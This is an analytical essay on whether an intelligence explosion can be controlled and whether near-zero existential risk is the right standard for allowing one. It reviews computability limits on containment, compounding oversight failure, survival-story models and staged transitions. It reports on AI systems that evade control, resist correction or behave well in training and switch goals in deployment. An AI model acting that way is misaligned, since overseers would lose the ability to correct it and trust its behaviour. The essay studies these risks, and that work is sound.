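# Whether an intelligence explosion can be controlled, and whether near-zero existential risk is the right standard for allowing one

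## What has to be decided, and the terms needed to decide it

An intelligence explosion is a fast, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability in which AI systems design their more capable successors. If it went far enough, it would produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The decision whether to let an intelligence explosion begin may fall to a company that is about to let its models run their own research, or to a government that could stop the company. Whoever decides has to settle whether anyone may start one at all and, if so, how large a chance of disaster they may accept.

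People disagree by a factor of many thousands about how much existential risk is acceptable. Under the near-zero standard, nobody may create superintelligence unless the existential risk of doing so is negligible. The best-known figure for this standard, the Compton threshold, is three in a million. Others would accept a risk of several per cent or more, either because they expect great benefits or because they think a less careful rival would otherwise build superintelligence first.

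### From Good's machine to a population of researchers

The argument that such a process is possible goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, he wrote, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some later quotations leave out this condition.

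Most of this is close to true by definition, but the "explosion" is not. A machine that can design a better one might make only a small improvement, or take a long time to do it. Suppose the first machine improves on its predecessor by 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later gain is half the one before. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20. If each gain is instead larger than the last and takes no longer to achieve, growth accelerates until it reaches a physical limit. Deciding which case applies requires evidence about how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much extra research a more capable AI can do.

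*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, replaces Good's single machine with a workforce of AI copies. It uses the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's research with AI assistance. In its example, one AI does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times, which gives a million researcher-years of work in every calendar year. The paper then considers only a tenfold speed-up, enough to fit a decade of AI development into one year. The example therefore leaves room for a great deal of waste, such as copies that duplicate each other's ideas or wait for the same chips. On the paper's account, a recursion becomes an explosion only if the rounds of improvement come fast enough and do not quickly level off.

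AI companies more often use the term "recursive self-improvement" than "intelligence explosion". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) applies the phrase to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. For this decision, the two terms mean nearly the same thing, though "recursion" makes it clearer that a population of AI systems is involved.

### What control would have to cover

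Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect the AI systems that matter. It doesn't have to begin with recursive self-improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a society that hands over one decision after another to AI systems, each for a sensible reason, until switching them off would wreck its economy. A single person could also cause loss of control by releasing a capable AI without safeguards.

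Controlling one AI system is a fairly well-bounded problem. The system stays the same while its developers test it, and if they find a fault, they can retrain it and test it again. In a recursion, the system keeps changing. By the time people understand one generation, the AIs doing the research may have built the next, and the safeguards that worked on the first may not fit the second. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the task to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission over the years. They conclude that control has to be a continuing process, because engineers can't foresee every failure when they design safeguards. They add that safeguards for current systems are only partly reliable, and that nobody can rehearse the later stages at full scale without risking the disaster the safeguards are meant to prevent.

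A good safety record for one model is weak evidence that the whole process is safe, because small failure rates can compound over generations. If safeguards carry over intact from one generation to the next 99% of the time, failures are independent, and nobody repairs the safeguards, the chance that they still hold after 20 generations is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Repairs between generations would raise that figure, while a success rate that falls as the systems become harder for people to check would lower it. Anthropic similarly worries that the rare misalignment its models show today (behaviour at odds with what their makers intend) could compound as models build their successors, and become harder to understand as it grows more frequent.

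### A risk taken once and a risk that builds up

Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second kind of outcome need not kill anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might set up a totalitarian regime that could never be overthrown. This could happen even if the rulers had perfect control of their AI, so existential catastrophe is not the same as loss of control. A brief loss of control would also not count as existential if people recovered from it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that people could recover after a recursion, because there would be no way to return to a safer configuration.

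Existential risk comes in two forms. Transition risk is the one-off risk of creating superintelligence. Background risk is the yearly risk, from nuclear war or engineered pandemics for instance, that builds up for as long as the world stays as it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called them step risk and state risk in *Superintelligence* (2014). The distinction helps explain why Good, despite his proviso about docility, also wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. That amounts to a claim that the background risk is larger than the transition risk.

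We can't check that claim by comparing the two numbers directly, because they have different units. A transition risk of 5% is a probability, while a background risk of 0.1% a year is a rate, which gives a probability only over a stated period. If the yearly risk is r and stays constant, the chance of catastrophe within T years is 1 − (1 − r)^T. At 0.1% a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), that chance is about 1% over ten years and reaches 5% after about 51 years. The 5% transition risk is therefore greater than the background risk over ten years but smaller than it over a century.

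Comparing the risks over the same period is not enough, because people who wait may still make the transition later. Let p₀ be the transition risk today and p₁ the risk a year from now, and assume that a successful transition would end the background risk. The chance of coming through safely is 1 − p₀ if we go ahead today and (1 − r)(1 − p₁) if we wait a year. Waiting is therefore safer whenever a year of safety work lowers the transition risk by more than roughly r, the background risk for that year. With the figures above, a fall from 5% to 4.9% would be just enough. The choice depends on how fast the transition risk is falling, which can't be inferred from its present size. If superintelligence removed only part of the background risk, the case for hurrying would be proportionally weaker.

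We also have to decide whose losses to include in the sums. On a person-affecting view, the only effects that matter are those on people who exist now or who will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, people who might come to exist because of our choices count too, so extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths it caused.

### How far AI already does the research

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, estimated that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The release was meant to let outsiders follow how much AI research is done by AI. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), "led" refers to the second-highest of six levels, which range from no AI involvement to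 full autonomy. At that level, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. No measured work had reached full autonomy, but Claude at least collaborated in over 90% of it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. Having a company's model grade its own contribution makes the estimate less reliable, though the rise since February is stronger evidence than the 26% figure itself if the grading stayed the same.

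People still made most of the research decisions. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude could make a small training program run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. To test judgement, the company took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's in 64% of cases. In a second set of 127 moments, where the human's move had been a good one, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

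METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating whether all this makes AI improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic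 risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

A second line of evidence is the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, which the company published in November 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

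The kink in that line may have an ordinary cause, so it would be a mistake to read it as the start of a recursion. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes it to OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up pretraining, which let two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power take effect at once. Indexes of overall capability show no matching break. To explain the mismatch, METR researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

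METR's estimate for Anthropic is also open to another interpretation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. A single speed-up at each company could mean that they adopted a new training method, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at different times, which would not require AI to have done the research. The record up to late 2026 therefore supports heavy automation and a likely speed-up, but the cause of the speed-up is still disputed.

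The main objection to any forecast of an explosion is that more intelligence would not speed up every part of research. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole goes only ten times faster. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck since Claude began writing most of it. Chip factories and power grids may be even tighter constraints, and AI progress may follow S-curves that flatten. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet stopped following its trend, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Full automation would also remove the human share of the work, which is currently the largest constraint under Amdahl's law, though it would not remove the constraint from chips. The objection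 is a good reason to doubt that growth would be unlimited, but a much weaker reason to expect control to be easy, because even a tenfold speed-up would leave overseers about five weeks for what used to take a year.

### Published probabilities of catastrophe

Estimates of the risk differ widely, partly because people are answering different questions. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten over the following hundred years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist in AI risk gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 published AI researchers about the chance of extinction, or similarly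 permanent and severe disempowerment, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5% and the mean 14.4%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said in December 2024 that the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years was 10% to 20%.

Even if these forecasts can be trusted, none is quite the number a decision-maker needs, which is the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence is built. Each forecast also includes the chance that nobody builds it in the period. If a forecaster gives 5% for catastrophe by 2100, thinks superintelligence has an even chance of arriving by then, and sees no danger from AI without it, the implied risk from the transition is 10%. People who discuss the transition itself tend to be more pessimistic. Hendrycks and colleagues give no percentage, but they call loss of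 control "highly likely and the default" if people start a full-speed recursion with the best present safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full recursive self-improvement would probably kill everyone if it came as soon as the current trend suggests. Even the superforecasters' much lower estimate of 0.38% is more than a thousand times the Compton threshold.

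### A hazard to manage, or a gamble

Some who accept that the danger is real think people can manage the transition. On this view, the risk depends on how fast the process goes, who watches it, and whether it stops when warning signs appear. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the uncertainties about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) rule out recursive self-improvement without human oversight. That leaves room for it under oversight. Kaplan was answering a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

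Others think no amount of management can make the transition safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They consider passing an early milestone poor evidence about a later one, because the later systems will be more capable than any their overseers have tested, and the first serious failure may leave no chance to try again.

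Hendrycks and colleagues describe control as a process that people could in principle sustain, but they judge that starting at full speed today would probably end in losing it, so they don't fit neatly into either camp. The two camps disagree about whether people can learn enough from the early, supervised steps of a recursion about the later steps, when a mistake could no longer be corrected.

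## Judging whether control is possible at all

Some writers think general reasoning already shows that people cannot control what recursive self-improvement produces, so they see no need to wait for evidence from its early steps. If they are right, no test result could justify going ahead, and there would be little reason to ask how much risk to accept. Their arguments draw on fields as different as computability theory and the philosophy of risk, and some are much stronger than others.

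### What computability theory rules out

The most formal argument extends Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Turing proved that no single procedure can answer correctly for every program and every input, so computer scientists call the problem undecidable. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that whether a program will harm people is also undecidable.

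Their proof starts by supposing that someone has a procedure, Harm, that can take any program and input and always report correctly whether running them would harm people. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T halts, carries out a harmful act. The new program does harm exactly when T halts, so applying Harm to it would reveal whether T halts, for any T and I. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and do harm only if it finds one. To predict whether it would do harm, we would have to settle the conjecture.

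To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could run any program a computer can run, with the state of the world as its input. They acknowledge that engineers can prove some programs correct, including some used in train scheduling, but only for narrow classes of programs and inputs. In their view, a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work within such narrow limits.

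The argument is weakest where it moves from "every program" to the program that someone actually builds. Undecidability means that no one procedure works for all programs, but it leaves open what people can prove about a particular one. Developers can design a system so that a proof is possible, and refuse to run anything they can't clear. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this option by definition, because they count a system as containable only if the controller stops it when it would do harm and allows it to run otherwise. Turing's result doesn't rule out a controller that may also stop harmless runs. A controller that blocks everything is safe but useless, so the important question is how much usefulness people must give up for a given level of safety, which the theorem doesn't address.

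*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, a 2024 paper, also disputes how Alfonseca and colleagues use Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result. The theorem covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. It is debatable whether harm is such a property, because harm depends partly on the world that receives the output. The direct proof from the halting problem does not rely on Rice's theorem, so this objection would not affect it.

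Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but describe how to build provably aligned systems. They start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which can produce an unlimited number of such systems. In one design, a "judge" function checks each output of a neural network and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so the system as a whole satisfies the judge whatever the network does.

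This guarantee covers only single outputs from a network that always finishes its computation. Engineers build AI agents by running a network in a loop, which may never end, and the guarantee then no longer holds unless the design forces a stop after a fixed number of steps. More seriously, somebody has to write a judge that recognises harm. Melo and colleagues assume that one exists, and admit that defining it would be the main difficulty in practice. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring AI systems to supply machine-checkable safety proofs with their code, because a proof is much easier to check than to find. Their scheme also depends on people specifying the right requirements.

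### Whether a proof can outlast the system it was about

Proving safety is harder in an intelligence recursion, because a successor soon replaces any system that has been proved safe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models one step of self-modification as a function that takes a program's description and returns its successor's. If the function turns at least some safe programs into unsafe ones, then Rice's theorem implies, under a few technical conditions, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status stays the same after the step. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, and therefore that no AI can be both fully general and certifiably safe.

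That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which again concerns all possible starting programs. A particular line of successors may be easy to certify. For example, a system might learn one new answer a day and pass every answer through the same fixed filter. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but one short proof would cover all its versions. Gumbau Mezquita requires only that a computer can carry out Φ and that Φ always gives a result, but developers can restrict it further. They could adopt a successor only when it comes with a proof that they have checked. They would then have to reject some safe successors that lack a proof, and progress might become very slow.

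Proof may also be possible in principle but infeasible in practice. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess. The game is finite, so a perfect strategy exists, but with roughly 10^44 positions, nobody can find it by exhaustive search. A fixed AI system on fixed hardware is also finite, but even a single network with a tiny 80-bit input has about 10^24 possible inputs.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, draws the broadest conclusion from results of this kind, which is that the control problem has no solution and the best we can hope for is "safer AI". He adds that where existential harm is possible, there is no such thing as partial safety. This matters for the near-zero standard, but less than it seems to, because the Compton threshold is very low but not zero. A theorem about infallible procedures does not establish whether people can reduce a risk to that level with fallible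 ones. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that we run billions of programs on connected machines with no formal guarantee of safety, and that for practical purposes we are right to be confident, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy is more convincing when he points out that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable either. Computer scientists usually check that a problem does not belong to a class of unsolvable problems before they commit resources to it, and AI developers have skipped this step. He quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible", a mathematical proof from stated axioms and "I can't see any way to do that". The computability results prove impossibility in the first sense, but only for an all-purpose safety test. This is a problem for a developer who plans to let AI systems design their successors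 freely and inspect the results afterwards. For other plans, pessimists can claim impossibility only in the second sense, where the evidence is empirical.

### Whether the more intelligent side always ends up in charge

The best-known empirical reason to doubt that control is possible comes from Geoffrey Hinton, whom Hendrycks and colleagues quote as saying that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. They add that AI after an intelligence explosion might be as hard for us to contain as an adult would be for a group of three-year-olds.

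The record is real, but it covers animals, children and adults, and none of the weaker parties designed the stronger one or could read its internal states. It also omits many counterexamples. Judges imprison people cleverer than themselves, and owners with no scientific training direct laboratories full of scientists. In these cases an organisation backs the less able party with its laws, money, records and guards.

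In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) conclude that human organisations could control AI, and that research should go into ways of doing so. They distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from techne, a wider ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. They argue that human intelligence has changed little over recorded history while human techne has grown enormously, which suggests that our power over the world comes mostly from techne. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does, so machines that matched people with poor tools would still have a long way to go to match people with the best, and the transition would probably be drawn out.

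The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, expects AI to pass through the range of human ability much more quickly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the board game Go, where within about a year AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Jebari and Lundborg could fairly answer that Go requires no laboratory, factory or staff, so it measures something close to pure intelligence.

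Their argument is weaker now on another point, because it gives people an advantage only while they hold the tools. At Anthropic, AI systems already work with much of the same software as the researchers, and the AI researchers in a recursion would themselves form an organisation. If AI systems acquire both intelligence and techne, the distinction between the two no longer helps us. Greater intelligence does not by itself bring control, but this is reassuring only if people keep the tools, the money and the legal authority, which would take deliberate effort when handing them over is profitable.

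### Whether there is only one chance

Engineers normally make dangerous technology safe by letting it fail and correcting it. That method fails for the late stages of a recursion if, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn, nobody can rehearse them safely. The problem is worse if MIRI is right that AI progress won't naturally stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can often add computing power by connecting more chips. If AI passes quickly through the human range, we will have little time to learn from systems that are strong enough to show the relevant faults but still weak enough for us to survive them.

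In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano separated two claims that this argument tends to treat as one. He accepted that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time that failure would be irreversible, but rejected the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expects AI to develop gradually enough that weaker systems will already have changed the world a great deal by the time anyone builds one that could take it over. Yampolskiy similarly concedes that we may get several attempts at the easier control problems and only one at the hardest.

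How much we can learn from earlier attempts depends on how closely they resemble the critical one. One kind of fault gives no warning. Melo and colleagues describe how a large model could pursue the intended objective throughout training, then switch to another in deployment. If such a model behaved well whenever it was too weak to gain from behaving badly, we could learn almost nothing from its good record about how it would behave once it was strong enough. Other faults, such as misreading instructions or pursuing a goal carelessly, would appear early and often.

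Warnings also have to change what people do. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what sort of accident might persuade humanity to ban further AI development. It would have to be large enough to shock people, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on a flaw engineers could fix. The Hindenburg disaster ended the airship business, and accidents at nuclear plants made new reactors much harder to build, but cars kill more than a million people a year and have not been banned. Small accidents are likely, but they wouldn't persuade people to ban AI development. An accident that would is unlikely, and one big enough to persuade everyone might leave few people alive to act on it.

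The philosopher Vredenburgh doubts that some kinds of danger will come with warnings. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a published reply to Cappelen and colleagues, she distinguishes an abrupt, centrally caused disaster from risk that accumulates as AI spreads through connected institutions and makes them fragile. Risk accumulated this way in banking before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so no failure was serious enough to prompt stricter rules until the whole system was weak. Regulators would have learned more from testing the system's resilience than from waiting for a bank to collapse. If AI makes society fragile in the same way, the absence of accidents may let the risk grow by giving regulators no reason to act.

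A weaker version of the one-chance argument still holds. There is probably a step beyond which people could not recover from failure, and nobody can test that exact step in advance. But people can learn from the steps before it, and will learn more if each step is small. Christiano's reply therefore supports a slow transition better than a fast one, in which the informative failures might come only weeks before the fatal one.

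### Whether a continuing process can reach near-zero risk

Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of this, so they describe control as a continuing process. They borrow a distinction from planning between tame and wicked problems. A tame problem, such as getting a current AI to follow instructions, has clear boundaries and a test of success. A wicked problem is open-ended, and each attempted fix can create new difficulties. They consider steering a population of fast-changing AI systems a wicked problem, and recommend safeguards that develop along with the systems and a constant search for failures nobody has thought of.

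This is sensible advice for managing a danger, but the near-zero standard limits the total risk, which has to be calculated from the risk of each step. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the chance of an unrecoverable failure at each generation, given that all earlier generations came through safely. The total risk is 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…, which is very nearly the sum of these chances when they are small. To keep the sum under three in a million over 20 equally risky generations, each may carry a risk of no more than 0.15 in a million. If the process goes on indefinitely, the risks must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite and small. For example, if the first step has a risk of 1.5 in a million and each later step has half the risk of the one before, the risks add up to three in a million.

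A process can be more reliable than its parts, because somebody may catch an error before it becomes irreversible. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault, and overseers catch and repair 99% of such faults in time. Then one generation in 10,000 fails irreversibly. Over 20 generations the risk is about 0.2%, which is more than 600 times the Compton threshold. To meet the threshold with the same fault rate, overseers would have to catch about 99.9985% of dangerous faults, including kinds they had never seen. Commercial aviation became extremely safe through a similar process, but that process relied on lessons from thousands of crashes, none of which endangered the rest of the world.

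Any realistic process would also use AI systems to check other AI systems, since people could not keep up. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor able to fully audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, which needs its own supervisor. The premise is too strong, since a supervisor can check a single proof, or veto an action it does not understand, without predicting everything the other system might do. But if the supervisor and the system it watches come from similar training, they may share the same blind spot, and adding more such supervisors would then help little.

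A series of decisions can also break a risk limit even when each decision meets it. Vredenburgh raises this problem for the precautionary principle, which tells decision-makers, very roughly, to avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Each decision to deploy a slightly more advanced AI adds so little risk that the principle permits it, though it would forbid the whole series. A near-zero limit applied to each decision separately would have the same problem. Twenty generations at three in a million each would bring the total to sixty in a million, though no single decision would have broken the rule. Whoever sets the limit must therefore apply it to the entire transition and give each generation only a share of it.

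A process could therefore reach near-zero risk, but only under conditions that Hendrycks and colleagues do not think hold today. The first step must already be very safe, later steps must become safer even as the systems become more capable, and the people in charge must be willing to stop for as long as they can't show that both are true. Hendrycks and colleagues base their warning that people would probably lose control on the unreliability of current safeguards, so it may not apply to a slower process with better ones.

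### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues suppose that AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and ask what could. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, within the next few thousand years. They find four possibilities, which they call survival stories. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might give it no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

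Humanity is lost only if all four stories fail, so the probability of doom is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on. This calculation does not assume that the stories are independent, because each figure after the first takes the earlier failures into account. For example, someone who thinks that a world too disorganised to ban AI would also be bad at overseeing it should give oversight a lower chance of success.

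The table gives five of their illustrative views. The last column is a further calculation from the same figures. It assumes that extremely powerful AI is built and that only alignment and oversight can still help.

| View | Scientific barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom | Chance of doom once powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 81% |
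| Supporter of a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Supporter of alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |

Moderate disagreements about each story multiply into very large disagreements about the outcome, which may partly explain why published estimates of the risk differ so much. The figures are illustrative and aren't evidence of the real chances, but they show how demanding the near-zero standard is. Even the strong optimist's one in 10,000 is about 33 times the Compton threshold. The last column is the relevant one for deciding whether to allow an explosion, since anyone who allows it can't count on a ban to prevent it. To bring the risk in that column down to the threshold of three in a million, alignment and oversight would each need a success rate of about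 99.8%, with the rate for oversight measured in worlds where alignment has already failed.

Cappelen and colleagues are especially doubtful about oversight, for reasons that apply to any long-running process. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as an operator, a regulator or an off switch, and small risks that are not perfectly correlated accumulate over time. Keeping the total risk over 2,000 years below 5% requires an average yearly risk of less than about one in 39,000, and keeping it below the Compton threshold requires less than about one in 670 million. AI might help to improve the safeguards, but they expect the safeguards to be ahead of the dangers at some times and behind at others, and over a long enough period one interval behind would be enough for oversight to fail. Success might also weaken safety, since developers whose systems are safe will be tempted to make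 them more powerful.

The argument that risk accumulates over thousands of years is strong if humanity must forever guard against AI systems that would destroy it given the chance. It is weaker if the danger lies mainly in the transition. An AI that shared our interests, and tried to ensure that its successors did too, could help us keep watch, and the yearly risk might then fall quickly enough for the total to stay small. The argument therefore applies with full force only if alignment has failed. Cappelen and colleagues assess alignment separately and find it hard, because AI systems would compete with us for resources and have reasons to resist our control.

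Vredenburgh has objected in print that the model treats each survival story as sufficient for safety. In the model, humanity is safe if scientific barriers stop AI well short of the power to destroy us by itself. If the risk accumulates, however, ordinary AI throughout finance, government and the armed forces could still leave society so fragile that some other shock brings it down. She would also broaden existential risk to include futures in which people survive with extremely low wellbeing, for instance because AI systems have taken most of the resources. Both changes raise the estimated danger. Cappelen and colleagues note that adding survival stories they left out would lower it, but they doubt that this would vindicate the strong optimist.

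### When partial safety makes things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that safety work may increase the danger. They ask us to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. We should refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall and will only let her climb higher first, so that she dies when she might have just broken an ankle.

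Their argument about AI has the same form. They argue that AI will at some point fail seriously, meaning that it will directly cause at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful AI is when this first happens, the worse we should expect the result to be. Safety measures delay the first serious failure, and AI becomes more powerful in the meantime. So if we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, we shouldn't take the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because the instruments don't become more dangerous while sterilisation prevents infections.

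An invented example shows how reliable safeguards would have to be to escape this conclusion. Suppose that without safeguards the first failure kills 10,000 people, and that with them it either never happens or happens later and kills a billion. If only the first failure matters, the safeguards reduce expected deaths only if they have a better than 99.999% chance of preventing it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne think safety can't come close to that, because it requires precision and harm doesn't.

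But the argument relies heavily on the assumption that only the first failure matters. A climber who breaks her ankle goes home, but AI developers might repair the system and carry on, in which case a world without safeguards would suffer the small disaster and then the large one as well. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne see part of this problem. They describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village, a town and a city, and agree that we should save the village even though the first attack will then be a bigger one. They answer that in the case of AI we can't be sure the later disasters will come regardless. That is true, but their argument then depends on an early, minor failure having a good chance of stopping or redirecting development. Elsewhere in the paper they call it "somewhat naive" to hope that even a more severe failure would stop development for good, and a milder one would presumably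 be even less likely to.

They give two other replies more credit. They accept that some measures could be worth having because they make a failure less harmful as well as delaying it, like handles fixed to the rock that a falling climber can grab. They also accept that their argument doesn't count against ordinary measures to limit damage, such as preparing an antiviral for a virus we know an AI is about to release, as long as these don't encourage faster development.

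Even if an early accident would lead to a ban, that alone would not justify letting one happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend work on "accident leveraging", or making accidents more likely to lead to restrictions, and they note that preventing accidents has a hidden drawback if it removes the occasion for a ban. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules loose in the hope of a useful disaster would be treating its victims as a mere means. A regulator who kept them loose for some other reason would avoid that objection, but would be relying on luck for an accident that shocked the world and that the world could survive.

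Partial safeguards can increase danger by encouraging people to take more risk, as when a climber goes higher because she has chalk. A safeguard that reduces the existential risk posed by recursive self-improvement from 20% to 5% makes people safer if the self-improvement was going to happen anyway, but puts them in more danger if the safeguard persuades a cautious government to allow what it would otherwise have stopped. A near-zero standard would prevent this if people kept to it, because no one would be allowed to build a more powerful system until the risk was below the limit.

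## Running the transition in stages, and how well the methods work today

A rule that forbids each more powerful system until the risk is low enough would in practice divide the transition into stages. Developers would agree on a limit for the next generation of AI, build a system up to that limit, and pause to test it. During the pause they would also improve their safeguards, with AI systems doing a growing share of that work. If the system and its safeguards passed, developers would raise the limit and begin the next stage. Otherwise they would wait or stop for good.

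The plan is attractive because people can learn from each stage before the next one begins. But every stage has to work, and each can fail in a different way.

### How each step can fail

Developers must set a capability limit before they know what the next system will be able to do. Training may go better than they expect, and a model can gain ability after its test when users give it better tools or more computing time. A system that was under the limit in March may therefore be over it by June. People would notice this failure when a model did something they thought it couldn't do, based on its score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, which makes developers more likely to discover late that a system is over the limit.

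Tests cover only the situations their designers thought to include. A fault they miss may show up as an incident soon after a model passes, or as a difference between the model's results on tests that developers trained against and its results on audits they held back. Some faults might give no warning before causing serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

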